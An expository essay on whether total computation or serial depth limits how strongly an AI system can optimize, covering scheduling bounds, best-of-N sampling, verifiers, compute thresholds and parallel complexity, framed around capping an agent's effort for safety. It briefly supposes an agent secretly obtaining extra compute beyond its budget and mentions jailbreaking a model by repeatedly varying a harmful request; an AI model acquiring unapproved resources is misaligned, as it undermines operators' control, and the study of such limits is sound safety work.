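# Total Computation and Serial Depth as Limits on How Strongly an AI System Can Optimize

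## Work, serial depth and optimization strength

A computation's work is the total number of operations it performs, however many processors share them. Its serial depth, also called its span or critical-path length, is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Two programs can do the same amount of work but differ greatly in serial depth. A program that tests a million passwords can run every test independently, so a million processors could finish the job in about the time of a single test. A program that applies a scrambling function to its own output a million times does just as much work, but extra processors don't help because each application needs the previous result.

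The distinction bears on mild optimization, a proposal in AI safety. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) named two main technical obstacles to making AI systems serve their operators' interests: specifying the right objective, and keeping the system's behavior acceptable when the objective is slightly wrong. Mild optimization is meant to address the second. It is defined on the forum LessWrong (2020) as having the agent pursue its goal in a gentler way instead of maximizing a fixed objective. This is meant to lessen the effect of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody optimizes hard for it.

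An obvious way to get mild optimization is to limit the agent's effort. The operator has to decide whether to limit total operations, consecutive steps or elapsed time, which are not interchangeable. In one hour, ten thousand processors can do more than a year's worth of one processor's computing. Whether they optimize any harder than one processor would in that hour depends on how much of the computation has to happen in sequence.

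How much a limit on effort must restrain an agent depends on the agent's goal. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, reserves the word "task" for goals that an agent cannot keep fulfilling better, at least by its own criterion, by applying more and more effort. An agent with such a goal soon runs out of uses for extra effort. The entry adds that every subprocess would need the same property, since a single one that improved memory efficiency "as far as possible" would give the agent an open-ended use for effort. If the goal or any subprocess lacks this property, the limit on effort has to restrain the agent by itself.

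### Two laws and a bound

*Scheduling Multithreaded Computations by Work Stealing* (Blumofe and Leiserson, 1999) represents a computation as a graph. Each point is an instruction that takes one time step, and an arrow from one instruction to another means that the second can run only after the first. The graph has no loops, because an instruction in a loop would have to run before itself. An instruction is ready once all its predecessors have run, and each processor can run at most one ready instruction per step.

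T₁ denotes the work and T∞ the serial depth, because a single processor needs T₁ steps and a machine with unlimited processors needs T∞. T_P is the shortest possible running time on P processors, which is the wall-clock time if steps are measured in seconds. Blumofe and Leiserson's example has 23 instructions and a longest chain of 10, so no machine, however large, can run it more than 2.3 times as fast as a single processor.

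Two lower limits on T_P follow at once. P processors complete at most P instructions in a step, so they need at least T₁/P steps. And the instructions on the longest chain have to run one at a time whatever the hardware, so the computation needs at least T∞ steps. Together:

T_P ≥ max(T₁/P, T∞)

What is less obvious is that almost any sensible scheduler comes close to this. Suppose the scheduler is greedy, meaning that it never leaves a processor idle while an instruction is ready. Some steps then keep all P processors busy. Each of these uses up P instructions, so there are at most T₁/P of them. In every other step at least one processor is idle, which under a greedy scheduler can happen only if all the ready instructions are running. Consider the longest chain among the instructions that have not yet run. Its first member has no unfinished predecessor (otherwise the chain would be longer),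 so it is ready, so it runs in this step, and the longest remaining chain shrinks by one. That can happen at most T∞ times. Adding the two counts gives

T_P ≤ T₁/P + T∞

The right-hand side is the sum of the two lower limits, so it is at most twice the larger one. A greedy schedule therefore takes at most twice as long as the best possible schedule.

Blumofe and Leiserson trace the result to papers that Ronald Graham published in 1966 and 1969 and to one by Richard Brent from 1974. Graham's *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (1966) allows tasks of any length, which matters when an operation is something like evaluating a plan. The proof starts from the task that finishes last and goes back to the latest moment before it began when some processor was idle. One of the task's predecessors must have been running at that moment, or the idle processor would have taken the task. Repeating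 this step from that predecessor gives a single chain of dependent tasks such that, whenever any processor is idle, another is working on the chain. Total idle time is therefore at most P − 1 times the length of the chain, which is at most T∞. Adding this to the work T₁ and dividing by P gives a slightly sharper bound, T₁/P + (1 − 1/P)T∞.

Brent (1974), in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, started with a computation that takes t steps and q operations on a machine with unlimited processors, and simulated it step by step on p processors. An original step with s operations then takes s/p steps, rounded up. Rounding adds at most 1 − 1/p per original step, so the total is at most t + (q − t)/p, which is Graham's bound in different notation.

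Both results are idealized. Brent ignored the time needed to fetch data and communicate between processors, which can be considerable on a large cluster. Still, in *Cilk*, a paper on a system for running parallel programs written in C, Blumofe, Joerg and colleagues found that work and critical path were enough to model performance accurately on both real and synthetic applications.

Graham's paper also shows that adding processors can make a job take longer. In his model, processors take tasks in the order of a fixed priority list. Shortening tasks or removing dependencies can also delay the finish. The order of the list matters too, and in one example, with seven tasks on three processors, reordering it cut the finishing time from 5 units to 3. Moving from n processors to n′ multiplies the time by at most 1 + (n − 1)/n′, which stays below two as long as the number of processors does not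 fall.

### Depth belongs to the computation

Work and serial depth are properties of a particular method of computing an answer, and another method can reach the same answer with a very different depth. For example, a nested expression of the form a₀ + x₁(a₁ + x₂(a₂ + …)) with 1,025 variables and constants takes 1,024 operations in sequence when evaluated from the innermost bracket outward, because each operation uses the result of the one before. Brent's main theorem is that p processors can evaluate any arithmetic expression with n variables and constants, however deeply nested, in time 4 log₂ n + 10(n − 1)/p. With 10,240 processors, the expression above would take about 41 steps.

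Rearranging the computation to shorten its chain of dependent steps takes extra work, up to roughly ten times as many operations. A chain that looks unavoidable may therefore reflect only how the program was written, and a system with spare hardware can sometimes shorten it. For some other problems, nobody knows such a rearrangement, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists. The case for serial depth as the limit rests on these inherently serial problems.

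### Amdahl's law

The best-known special case of these bounds is the law of the computer architect Gene Amdahl. It concerns a program with a share s of its work in one unbroken chain, while the rest splits into independent pieces as small as one likes. The serial depth is then sT₁. During the chain all processors but one stand idle, and afterwards all of them work, so the running time is exactly what Brent's formula gives:

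T_P = T₁ · (s + (1 − s)/P)

If a fraction s of a program must run serially and the rest divides evenly among P processors, the speedup over a single processor is 1/(s + (1 − s)/P), which never exceeds 1/s. When 5 percent of a program is serial, a hundred processors make it about 17 times as fast, and no number of processors makes it more than 20 times as fast. For any computation, the speedup is at most T₁/T∞, where T₁ is the running time on one processor and T∞ is the running time on an unlimited number of processors. Blumofe and Leiserson call this ratio the parallelism of the computation.

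### A search over 1,024 plans

Suppose an agent has to choose among 1,024 plans, and evaluating one plan takes 60 seconds on one processor. The agent then finds the best plan by a knockout. At each stage it compares the remaining plans in pairs, taking one second per comparison, and keeps the better of each pair. One plan is left after ten stages. Each comparison eliminates one plan, so the knockout takes 1,023 comparisons. The work is 1,024 × 60 + 1,023 = 62,463 seconds. The longest chain is one evaluation followed by ten comparisons, so the serial depth is 70 seconds.

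Here is how long the search takes if the agent evaluates all the plans first and then holds the knockout, next to the two bounds:

| Processors | Lower bound (seconds) | Time taken (seconds) | Upper bound (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62,463 | 62,463 | 62,533 |
| 16 | 3,904 | 3,907 | 3,974 |
| 512 | 122 | 130 | 192 |
| 1,024 | 70 | 70 | 131 |
| 1,000,000 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The same search takes over 17 hours on one processor and little more than a minute on 1,024. Beyond that point extra processors have nothing to do. (The arrangement of the comparisons matters too. If the agent compared each plan in turn with the best so far, the work would be the same and the serial depth would rise to 1,083 seconds.)

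If this agent has two minutes of clock time, a single processor can evaluate two plans, while 1,024 processors can finish the whole search with time to spare. A limit on total processor time would restrict both machines equally. A limit on serial depth would hardly restrict a search like this, because increasing the number of plans from 1,024 to 1,048,576 raises the depth only from 70 seconds to 80, while the work grows to about two years of processor time.

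An agent might improve one plan through 1,024 successive revisions, each taking 60 seconds and starting from the result of the last. Its work and its serial depth are then both 61,440 seconds. In two minutes it can complete only two revisions, however many processors it runs on.

### Counting optimization in bits

Seconds and operations are costs. To ask which of them limits optimization one also needs a measure of what the costs buy, and the usual candidate comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, an essay by one of the early writers on AI risk. It needs two ingredients: a ranking of the possible outcomes by preference, and a measure over them, which says how much of the space each set of outcomes takes up. (If the outcomes are finite in number, one can simply count them.) Take the outcome that the process reached, collect every outcome that ranks at least as high, and find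 what share of the whole space they occupy. The optimization strength is the number of halvings that lead from the whole space down to that share:

strength in bits = log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least as good)

An outcome in the top half scores at least 1 bit, and one in the top millionth scores about 20. Plans can be scored the same way. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky suggested asking how improbably high a plan's expected utility is relative to a measure over all possible plans. If the 1,024 plans in the example are drawn at random from a much larger space, the best of them will typically be near the top thousandth of that space and score about 10 bits. This procedure is best-of-N sampling with N = 1,024. The score is the same whether the search takes 17 hours on one processor or 70 seconds on 1,024.

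The main weakness of the bit count is that it depends on the measure, and the definition doesn't settle which measure is right. If the 1,024 plans are the only ones and each counts equally, the single best plan scores 10 bits. If we then add useless plans that no agent would consider, until there are 1,048,576, the same plan, found by the same computation, scores 20 bits. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his definition is "relative to a measure and a preference ordering", and that for most real problems nobody can calculate the figure exactly. He added that people judge a solution against what comes easily to them, so they give little credit for an obvious answer even if a random generator would almost never produce it.

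For a language model, one natural choice of measure is the model's own distribution of answers before any search or selection. The bits then count what the search adds and exclude what the model gained from training, which is reasonable for studying limits on effort at run time. But bit counts are comparable only under the same measure, and this choice gives each model a different one. A strong model's first answer scores about 1 bit on average, while a weak model can score 10 bits by searching hard and still end up with a worse answer.

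The scale also ignores how much better one outcome is than another, since it uses only their ranks. An eleventh bit may bring a trivial improvement or an enormous one. A choice between two equally weighted outcomes can never register more than 1 bit, even if one of them is the end of the world and the agent computes for a century to bring it about. This limits the scale's usefulness for mild optimization, because the harm feared from extreme plans need not grow in proportion to the number of bits.

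Readers of the two essays also objected that the measure ignores the resources used. One said that it leaves out the number of trials and the number of trials in series on the critical path. Another said that exhaustive search would be the best algorithm under such a measure. Yudkowsky had deliberately kept resources separate. He proposed measuring optimization first and then dividing by the resources used, and he reserved the word "intelligence" for the result.

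Dividing optimization power by time alone would be a mistake. In the comments on a repost by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, Richard Kennaway asked whether optimization power should be a rate in bits per second. He objected that this would make it proportional to clock speed, although nobody can make a desk calculator intelligent by running it a billion times faster. Measuring optimization strength separately from work and serial depth also helps in studying limits, because one can then ask how many bits of optimization each of the two makes possible.

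### Three possible answers

Much of the evidence on that question concerns language models, which read and write text in tokens (words or pieces of words). A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, which produces the next token. A chain of thought is text the model writes and reads back before answering. Each new token depends on those before it, so a longer chain of thought adds both work and serial depth, while generating a thousand separate answers to the same question adds only work.

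Total computation, serial depth, or both may limit how strongly an AI system can optimize. If total computation is the limit, a thousand short attempts run in parallel are as dangerous or useful as one long line of reasoning that uses the same total, and an operator should count operations. If serial depth is the limit, extra processors add little once the longest chain of dependent steps is as short as it can be, and a cap on consecutive steps, or even on hours, would restrain an agent however much hardware it could reach. Both may matter because search proceeds in rounds. The agent makes a batch of evaluations in parallel in each round and can use the results only in the next one. Total computation then limits how much the agent can learn in a round, and serial depth limits how many rounds it gets.

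## The case that total computation is the limit

The simplest argument for limiting work is that it also limits serial depth. Every operation on the longest chain counts toward the total, so depth can never exceed work. An agent limited to a million operations cannot run a chain of more than a million steps. A cap on depth alone does not limit work, which can still grow as hardware is added, as in the search over 1,024 plans.

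Work is also the requirement that no hardware removes. A single processor can reach the same answer as any parallel computation, only later, by carrying out the operations of each step one after another. With one processor, Brent's bound on running time equals the number of operations. So if the agent has no deadline, one processor can find whatever a million processors can find, with the same number of operations.

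Sampling gives the view its most direct support, because there the gain depends only on how many candidates the agent can afford.

### What N draws buy

Suppose an agent draws N plans independently from some distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. Give each plan a quantile, meaning the share of the distribution that scores no higher. If there are no ties, the quantile of a random draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of the N draws lies below a given quantile t only if all of them do, which has probability t^N. The average quantile of the best draw is therefore

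∫₀¹ (1 − t^N) dt = 1 − 1/(N + 1) = N/(N + 1)

On average, then, a share of 1/(N + 1) of the distribution is at least as good as the chosen plan. That is log₂(N + 1) halvings, or practically log₂ N: 10 bits for 1,000 draws and 20 bits for a million. (Averaging the bit scores instead of the shares gives about 0.8 bits more, because a few lucky searches score very high.)

Each additional bit of optimization doubles the computation required. An agent that secretly obtains ten times its compute budget therefore gains only a little over three bits, but an operator who cuts the budget to a thousandth removes only about ten.

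Capping the number of draws at N limits the chance of choosing any particular kind of plan. The chosen plan is always one of the N draws, so if a kind of plan turns up with probability p in a single draw, the agent chooses it with probability at most N × p, however the scorer ranks the plans. For example, if each draw has a one-in-a-billion chance of being catastrophic, an agent that picks the best of 1,000 draws has at most a one-in-a-million chance of choosing a catastrophic plan. This limit is low only if catastrophic plans are rare in the distribution the agent draws from.

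The usual measure of how far selection moves the whole distribution is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It takes the natural logarithm of how much likelier each output has become and averages this over the outputs of the new process. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The best of N draws has density N·t^(N−1) at quantile t, where a single draw has density 1. The average of ln(N·t^(N−1)) is ln N plus N − 1 times the average of ln t, and for the best of N draws the average of ln t is −1/N. This gives

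divergence = ln N − (N − 1)/N nats

which is 5.9 nats (8.5 bits) for 1,000 draws and 12.8 nats (18.5 bits) for a million.

Many papers on language models treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound, assuming finitely many possible outputs and no two with the same score. A language model can produce the same answer repeatedly, and repeated answers add nothing to the selection. With two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or one bit, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when N² times the probability of the likeliest output is far below 1, as with long free-form answers and moderate N. The paper also showed that the selected answer beats a fresh draw from the same model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which matches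 the average quantile above.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same bound and its counterparts for other measures. In the opposite direction, averaging over the original model's outputs, the bound is N − 1 − ln N, which grows almost in proportion to N. Best-of-1,000 stays fairly close to the model in the first direction, but it almost never returns an answer that is ordinary for the model.

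### Repeated sampling in practice

If a model solves a problem in one of every 1,000 samples, finding a correct answer takes roughly 1,000 samples, or ten bits of selection. Drawing many samples per problem therefore measures how many problems can be solved with a given number of bits. The standard measure is coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) made the approach widely known. The study drew up to 10,000 independent samples per problem on sets of mathematics and programming problems, and up to 250 on SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real software faults. Coverage kept rising as the number of samples grew over four orders of magnitude. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, went from 0.02 percent to 7.1 percent on competitive programming problems, and the even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27 percent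 to 57 percent on mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of the problems with one attempt and 56 percent with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43 percent. But sampling can only find solutions that the model has a realistic chance of producing, and no Pythia model solved any of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

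The curves rose more slowly than a simple calculation predicts. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. Yet the average failure rate across a whole benchmark shrank only as a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the exponential decline on each problem and traced the slower average decline to a small number of very hard problems, which account for nearly all the remaining failures once the others are solved. The paper found the same pattern in jailbreaking, where an attacker keeps varying a harmful request until a model complies. Llama 3 8B was an exception because it complied with every request within the allowed number of attempts, leaving no hard cases to slow the average decline.

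More recent models also solve more problems when given more attempts, but the gains shrink as attempts are added. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) ran GPT-5 on 290 difficult mathematics problems 32 times. One run solved 29 percent, and all 32 together solved 46 percent. The first doubling of the number of runs added 5.4 percentage points, and the last added 1.5. GPT-5 then had another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems and solved none of them. Epoch AI estimated that the share of problems solved would level off below 50 percent, though it could not exclude very slow growth beyond that. This limit applied only to GPT-5, and later models have gone well past it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that ten extra runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 38 percent of the problems in the benchmark's hardest tier, including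 one that no model had solved before.

Formal proofs are the cleanest test, since a program can check every attempt. In *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model with 32 billion parameters wrote proofs in Lean, a language whose checker rejects any invalid step. Of 672 problems from the Putnam competition for university students, the model solved 48 with 32 attempts per problem, 59 with 64 and 93 with 2,048. Going from 32 attempts to 2,048 took 64 times the work and not quite doubled the number of problems solved. With about the same estimated amount of attention computation, independent attempts solved 88 problems and a system that revised its proofs after errors solved 86. The two systems used different models, however, so this comparison can't show which method is better.

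### Recognizing a good answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if a correct answer appears anywhere among the samples. But an agent has to return or act on one sample, so it needs a way to pick a correct one. Brown and colleagues tested three methods that use no answer key: taking the most common answer, taking the answer rated highest by a reward model (a network trained to score answers), and taking a vote weighted by those ratings. On the mathematics problems, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9 percent to 98.44 percent. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy with any of the three methods was from 40.50 percent to 41.41 percent.

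Voting fails because, as the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, even if that answer is wrong. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) sets this out formally. If the model gives a certain wrong answer 40 percent of the time and the right one 30 percent of the time, a vote among five samples will sometimes pick the right answer, but a vote among a thousand almost never will.

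Answers picked by a learned verifier can also stop improving as more samples are drawn. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 samples on a set of hard problems raised coverage from 60.32 percent to 68.93 percent, but the accuracy of the answers picked with a fixed, trained verifier stayed at about 38 percent.

More sampling cannot give a selector information that the samples don't contain. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves this with a small example. A model proposes actions uniformly at random from a fixed set. One of the actions is unsound, but which one depends on facts that don't affect the proposals. The samples therefore have the same distribution whichever action is unsound, and a selector cannot identify that action even from an unlimited number of them. *When does a scaling result justify a different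 allocation?* (2026) similarly cautions against treating coverage as performance, because an answer key gives the evaluator information that a deployed system may lack. This objection doesn't apply to the Lean results, but it applies in part to the programming results, since Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 competition problems rejected solutions listed as correct.

How reliable must the checker be? *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes a verifier that accepts correct candidates with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f. If a fraction p of candidates is correct, a draw passes with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). When the agent returns a candidate that passed, it succeeds with probability

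(τp/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the success rate can't exceed the first factor, however many candidates are drawn. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 1 percent of wrong ones. If one candidate in 100 is correct, ten draws give a success rate of 9.2 percent, against 9.6 percent with a perfect verifier. With 1,000 draws, success is almost certain with the perfect verifier but only about 50 percent likely with the imperfect one. If only one candidate in 1,000 is correct, the imperfect verifier limits the success rate to 9 percent. Sampling has the most to offer on hard problems, but those problems also need the most reliable verifiers.

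When the checker gives scores, more draws can make the result worse. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score follow bell curves, and correct answers have the higher mean but wrong ones the wider spread. With few draws the mean decides, so accuracy rises. With many draws the extremes decide, and accuracy eventually falls toward zero. The turn comes at roughly

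N* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²) )

If the means differ by 1, N* is about 3,000 when the standard deviations differ by 0.25 and about 7 when they differ by 0.5. Yano and colleagues present N* as a rough scale, not the best number of draws. Even so, the formula shows that the safe amount of search depends sharply on details of the scorer that an operator will rarely know.

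Choosing the best of N draws applies log₂ N bits of optimization, as measured by the scorer's ranking of outcomes. If the scorer is flawed, the same number of bits is applied toward the wrong target. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it strengthens the case for capping the number of draws, since a low cap stops the search before the scorer's errors dominate.

### Operation counts in law

Some lawmakers have already adopted a version of the work view. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications), and providers of such models have had legal duties since August 2025. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the United States, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Both thresholds were based on total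 operations, regardless of how many had to happen in sequence.

Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argued that compute thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. Her main objection was that the relation between training operations and ability keeps changing. Better data and training methods let small models outperform larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent as many parameters. She also objected that no government had justified its choice of number, and that the rules did not specify how to count operations and ignored computation after training. She recommended a threshold that changes with each year's models and an index that combines several measures.

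A threshold based on training computation leaves out computation used after training, which can be a large omission. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated how far computation after training can replace computation during it. For most language tasks, they expected that using 10 to 100 times as much computation per answer would reduce the training computation needed by about a factor of 10. For tasks where answers are easy to check and failed attempts matter little, such as programming and formal proof, they expected that using 100,000 to a million times as much per answer would reduce it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. On such tasks, a model trained with 10²² operations might match one trained with 10²⁵, but the threshold would not reflect this. They doubted that many economically important tasks are of this kind.

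Defenders of the thresholds usually say that they are only a first filter. A model that crosses a threshold faces reporting duties and closer scrutiny, and under the EU's law its provider can argue that it does not pose systemic risk. This is a good answer to the complaint that some large models are harmless, because a later review can clear them. It is a weak one to the complaint that some small models are dangerous, because a model below the threshold may never be reviewed.

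### Equal work, unequal results

The main objection to treating total computation as the limit is that the same amount can produce very different amounts of optimization. Brown and colleagues compared two Llama-3 models at equal numbers of inference operations. On three sets of mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter model always had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter model because it could make many more attempts. On competitive programming, the larger model almost always did better.

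Training can make a larger difference than the number of attempts. With 32 attempts per problem on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems in formal mathematics, the smallest Pythagoras-Prover (4 billion parameters) solved 86.1 percent, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (671 billion) solved 82.4 percent. Someone who holds that total computation is the limit can fairly reply that the small model benefits from earlier computation, since models with up to 235 billion parameters helped to produce its training data. But including that computation makes the limit hard to enforce, because an operator can count the operations of a running agent but not the computation that went into its weights or into whatever it can look up. In Epoch AI's collection of FrontierMath runs, the one system with web search solved 14 problems that nothing else had solved, while 32 runs of GPT-5 added only one.

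How the agent arranges its operations also matters. A thief facing a six-digit lock may need a million tries if the lock reveals only whether the whole code is right, but at most 60 if a click signals each correct digit. For checking answers, longer reasoning may also help more than extra attempts. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that letting the model gpt-oss-20B reason longer raised its score at finding faulty steps in proofs from 59.69 to 70.93, while choosing among up to 16 quick judgments hardly helped.

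A budget in operations therefore has to be low enough to limit the agent even if it arranges those operations in the most effective way it might find. That budget can be far lower than independent sampling would suggest. Even with the same number of operations, independent samples cannot replace a chain of dependent steps such as the repeated scrambling function.

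## The case that serial depth is the limit

If choosing good plans requires computations like the repeated scrambling function, an agent allowed only a limited number of consecutive steps cannot make up for the missing steps by adding hardware. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) argues that many tasks people want AI systems to perform require such computations.

To support the claim that serial depth is the limit, one has to show that no feasible method takes a much shorter chain of steps than the usual one. Even if the usual method is a long chain, a rearrangement may shorten it, as Brent's did for nested arithmetic expressions. Complexity theory can rule out much shorter methods only under unproven assumptions.

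### NC and P

Complexity theorists mostly study decision problems, which have a yes-or-no answer. This loses little, since choosing among 2^k options amounts to answering k yes-or-no questions. P is the class of decision problems that a single processor can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n.

NC, short for "Nick's Class", contains the problems that a parallel machine can solve much faster than that. The time may grow no faster than a fixed power of log n (polylogarithmic time), and the number of processors no faster than a fixed power of n. For an input of a million bits, (log₂ n)² is only about 400. The equivalent circuits have polylogarithmic depth and a polynomial number of gates. Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of polynomially many in polynomial time.

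Many everyday problems are in NC, including sorting a list and finding the connected parts of a network. *Are Parallel Machines Always Faster Than Sequential Machines?* (Mak, 1993) gives both as examples of problems for which parallel algorithms are faster than the best known sequential ones. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in P are not in NC, but nobody has proved it. Every claim that a problem in P is inherently serial depends on NC ≠ P.

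### The circuit value problem

The standard candidate for a problem outside NC is the circuit value problem, which is to determine whether a given circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates outputs 1 on a given input of zeros and ones. The obvious method is to order the gates so that each comes after the gates that feed it, then evaluate them one by one.

Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that the circuit value problem, which asks what a given circuit outputs on a given input, is P-complete. This means that it is in P and that every other problem in P can be translated into it. The translation represents a machine's t-step computation as a circuit, in which layers of gates compute each state of the machine from the previous one. The circuit's output is then the machine's answer.

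The translation has to be easy, because with polynomial time it could solve the original problem and produce a trivial circuit containing the answer. Umans's *Complexity Theory Lectures* therefore limits the translation to a logarithmic amount of memory, and any computation within that limit is in NC. A fast parallel algorithm for the circuit value problem would thus yield one for every problem in P. The same is true of the many other known P-complete problems. The main evidence that NC ≠ P is that nobody has found a fast parallel algorithm for any of them.

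Brent's method doesn't work on circuits because a circuit can use the same intermediate result many times. In a formula, each result feeds into only one later operation, so the formula has the shape of a tree. Evaluating formulas is in NC, as *A Generalization of Spira's Theorem and Circuits with Small Segregators or Separators* notes. Copying every reused result turns a circuit into a formula, but the number of copies can double with each layer, so a circuit 100 layers deep may need about 2^100 copies.

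Whether a problem is in NC is only a rough guide to how much extra processors help in practice. An algorithm that takes (log₂ n)³ steps does not beat one that takes n steps until n exceeds about 1,000. Problems outside NC can still be solved much faster with extra processors. If the longest chain in a million-gate circuit is 1,000 gates, enough processors could evaluate the circuit in 1,000 steps. The circuit value problem stays P-complete even when the longest chain is limited to the square root of the number of gates, because adding enough idle gates brings any circuit within that limit.

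### Trading depth for width

The definition of NC limits the number of processors because a limit on depth alone would not restrict which functions can be computed. With a table that has a row for every possible input, a circuit can compute any function in two layers of gates, by comparing the input with all the rows at once and passing on the answer from the matching row. But a table for n-bit inputs has 2^n rows, and at 300 bits that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Filling in the table also means doing the long computation beforehand. The usual definition of NC excludes this precomputation too, by requiring that a machine with very little memory be able to write out the circuit.

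Small tables can shorten a circuit with fewer resources. If each gate has two inputs, its output depends on at most 2^k of the values k layers below, so a table with 2^(2^k) rows can replace those k layers with two. Replacing five layers this way takes up to 4.3 billion rows per gate, and replacing ten takes up to 2^1,024.

In *Parallelizing Time With Polynomial Circuits*, Williams describes this method, which goes back to Chandra, Stockmeyer and Vishkin. He also proves the stronger result that a parallel machine with polynomially many processors can carry out any sequential computation of t steps in time proportional to t/log t. For a trillion steps, that is a speedup of about 40 times, ignoring constant factors, and it requires an enormous number of processors. Reducing the depth further takes even more, because the size of Williams's circuits at depth d includes a factor of about 2^(t/d),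 which is squared when the depth is halved.

The Turing machine is the standard model of a sequential computer. As Mak reports, Patrick Dymond and Martin Tompa proved that a parallel machine with exponentially many processors can carry out T steps of any Turing machine in time proportional to √T. A trillion steps would shrink to about a million, again ignoring constants.

A newer theorem gives almost the same speedup with an argument that is easier to follow. *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation* (Shalunov, 2025) builds on Williams's recent proof that a Turing machine can redo any t-step computation using only about √(t log t) bits of memory. A machine with s bits of memory has about 2^s possible states. Suppose each state has its own processor, which records the state that comes next. In every round, each processor looks up the state it has recorded and replaces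 its own record with that state's record. The records then point 2, 4 and 8 steps ahead, and after about s rounds they reach the end of the computation. For a million steps, s is about 4,500, so the time falls to several thousand rounds, but the machine needs about 2^4,500 processors.

So no computation is serial in an absolute sense. Anyone who claims that serial depth is the limit assumes that the number of processors is limited, and therefore the work done per step. This assumption is safe for real agents, because no one can build even 2^300 processors.

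### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if it is in NC and inherently serial if it is not, and they assume that NC ≠ P. They hypothesize that for many important machine-learning problems, "increasing parallel computation alone is insufficient", and progress requires more serial computation. They object that researchers usually report a model's size and operation count as single numbers, which treats width and depth as interchangeable. A single pass through a transformer, the network behind most language models, is parallel by their definition.

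Their simplest case is Rule 110, a cellular automaton made up of a row of cells, each on or off, and a rule that produces the next row. A cell is off in the next row if it and its two neighbors are all on or all off, or if only the left neighbor is on. Otherwise it is on. The problem is to predict a given cell's state N rows later.

Some cellular automata have shortcuts. Under Rule 90, a cell is on if exactly one of its two neighbors was on in the previous row. A cell is therefore on after 1,024 rows if exactly one of the cells 1,024 places to its left and right was on at the start, so there is no need to compute the rows in between. But Rule 110 can simulate any computer with only a polynomial slowdown, which makes predicting it P-complete. If NC ≠ P, no general shortcut can predict Rule 110 in polylogarithmic time on polynomially many parallel processors.

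Many-body mechanics is hard for a similar reason. In 1982 Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed that billiard balls bouncing off each other and off walls can act as logic gates. A fast parallel method for predicting any such arrangement could therefore evaluate any circuit quickly. But the proof requires carefully placed balls, and it has little bearing on an ordinary gas, where people want the pressure and not the position of each molecule.

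Liu and colleagues extend the argument to video. A system that keeps track of every object can compute the next frame with little computation. If it loses track of an object that has gone out of view, it has to simulate the object's motion forward from the last reliable observation.

The case is looser for mathematical questions. The solution to a school word problem can be drawn as a graph of arithmetic steps, each using earlier results, and Liu and colleagues note that this graph resembles a circuit. However, typical school problems need only a few steps. When a solution uses each intermediate result only once, it is a nested expression, which can be rewritten as a shallow circuit by Brent's theorem.

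### A theorem about decisions

Liu and colleagues offer a proof for sequential decisions. It starts from a problem about circuits in which AND and OR gates alternate. Given a circuit and its inputs, the problem is to find the depth of the deepest gate that outputs 1, where a gate's depth is the length of the longest path to it from an input. Lefteris Kirousis and Paul Spirakis proved in 1988 that even estimating this depth to within a constant factor is P-complete.

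Liu and colleagues turned the problem into a game. The agent sees such a circuit next to a plain chain of k gates, all of which output 1. It picks a gate from one of the two, and the other disappears. It may then pick one more gate per step, with enough steps to pick every gate it wants. If all the gates it picked output 1, its reward is the depth of the deepest one, and otherwise zero. To make a good first move, the agent has to know roughly whether the circuit's deepest gate that outputs 1 is deeper than k.

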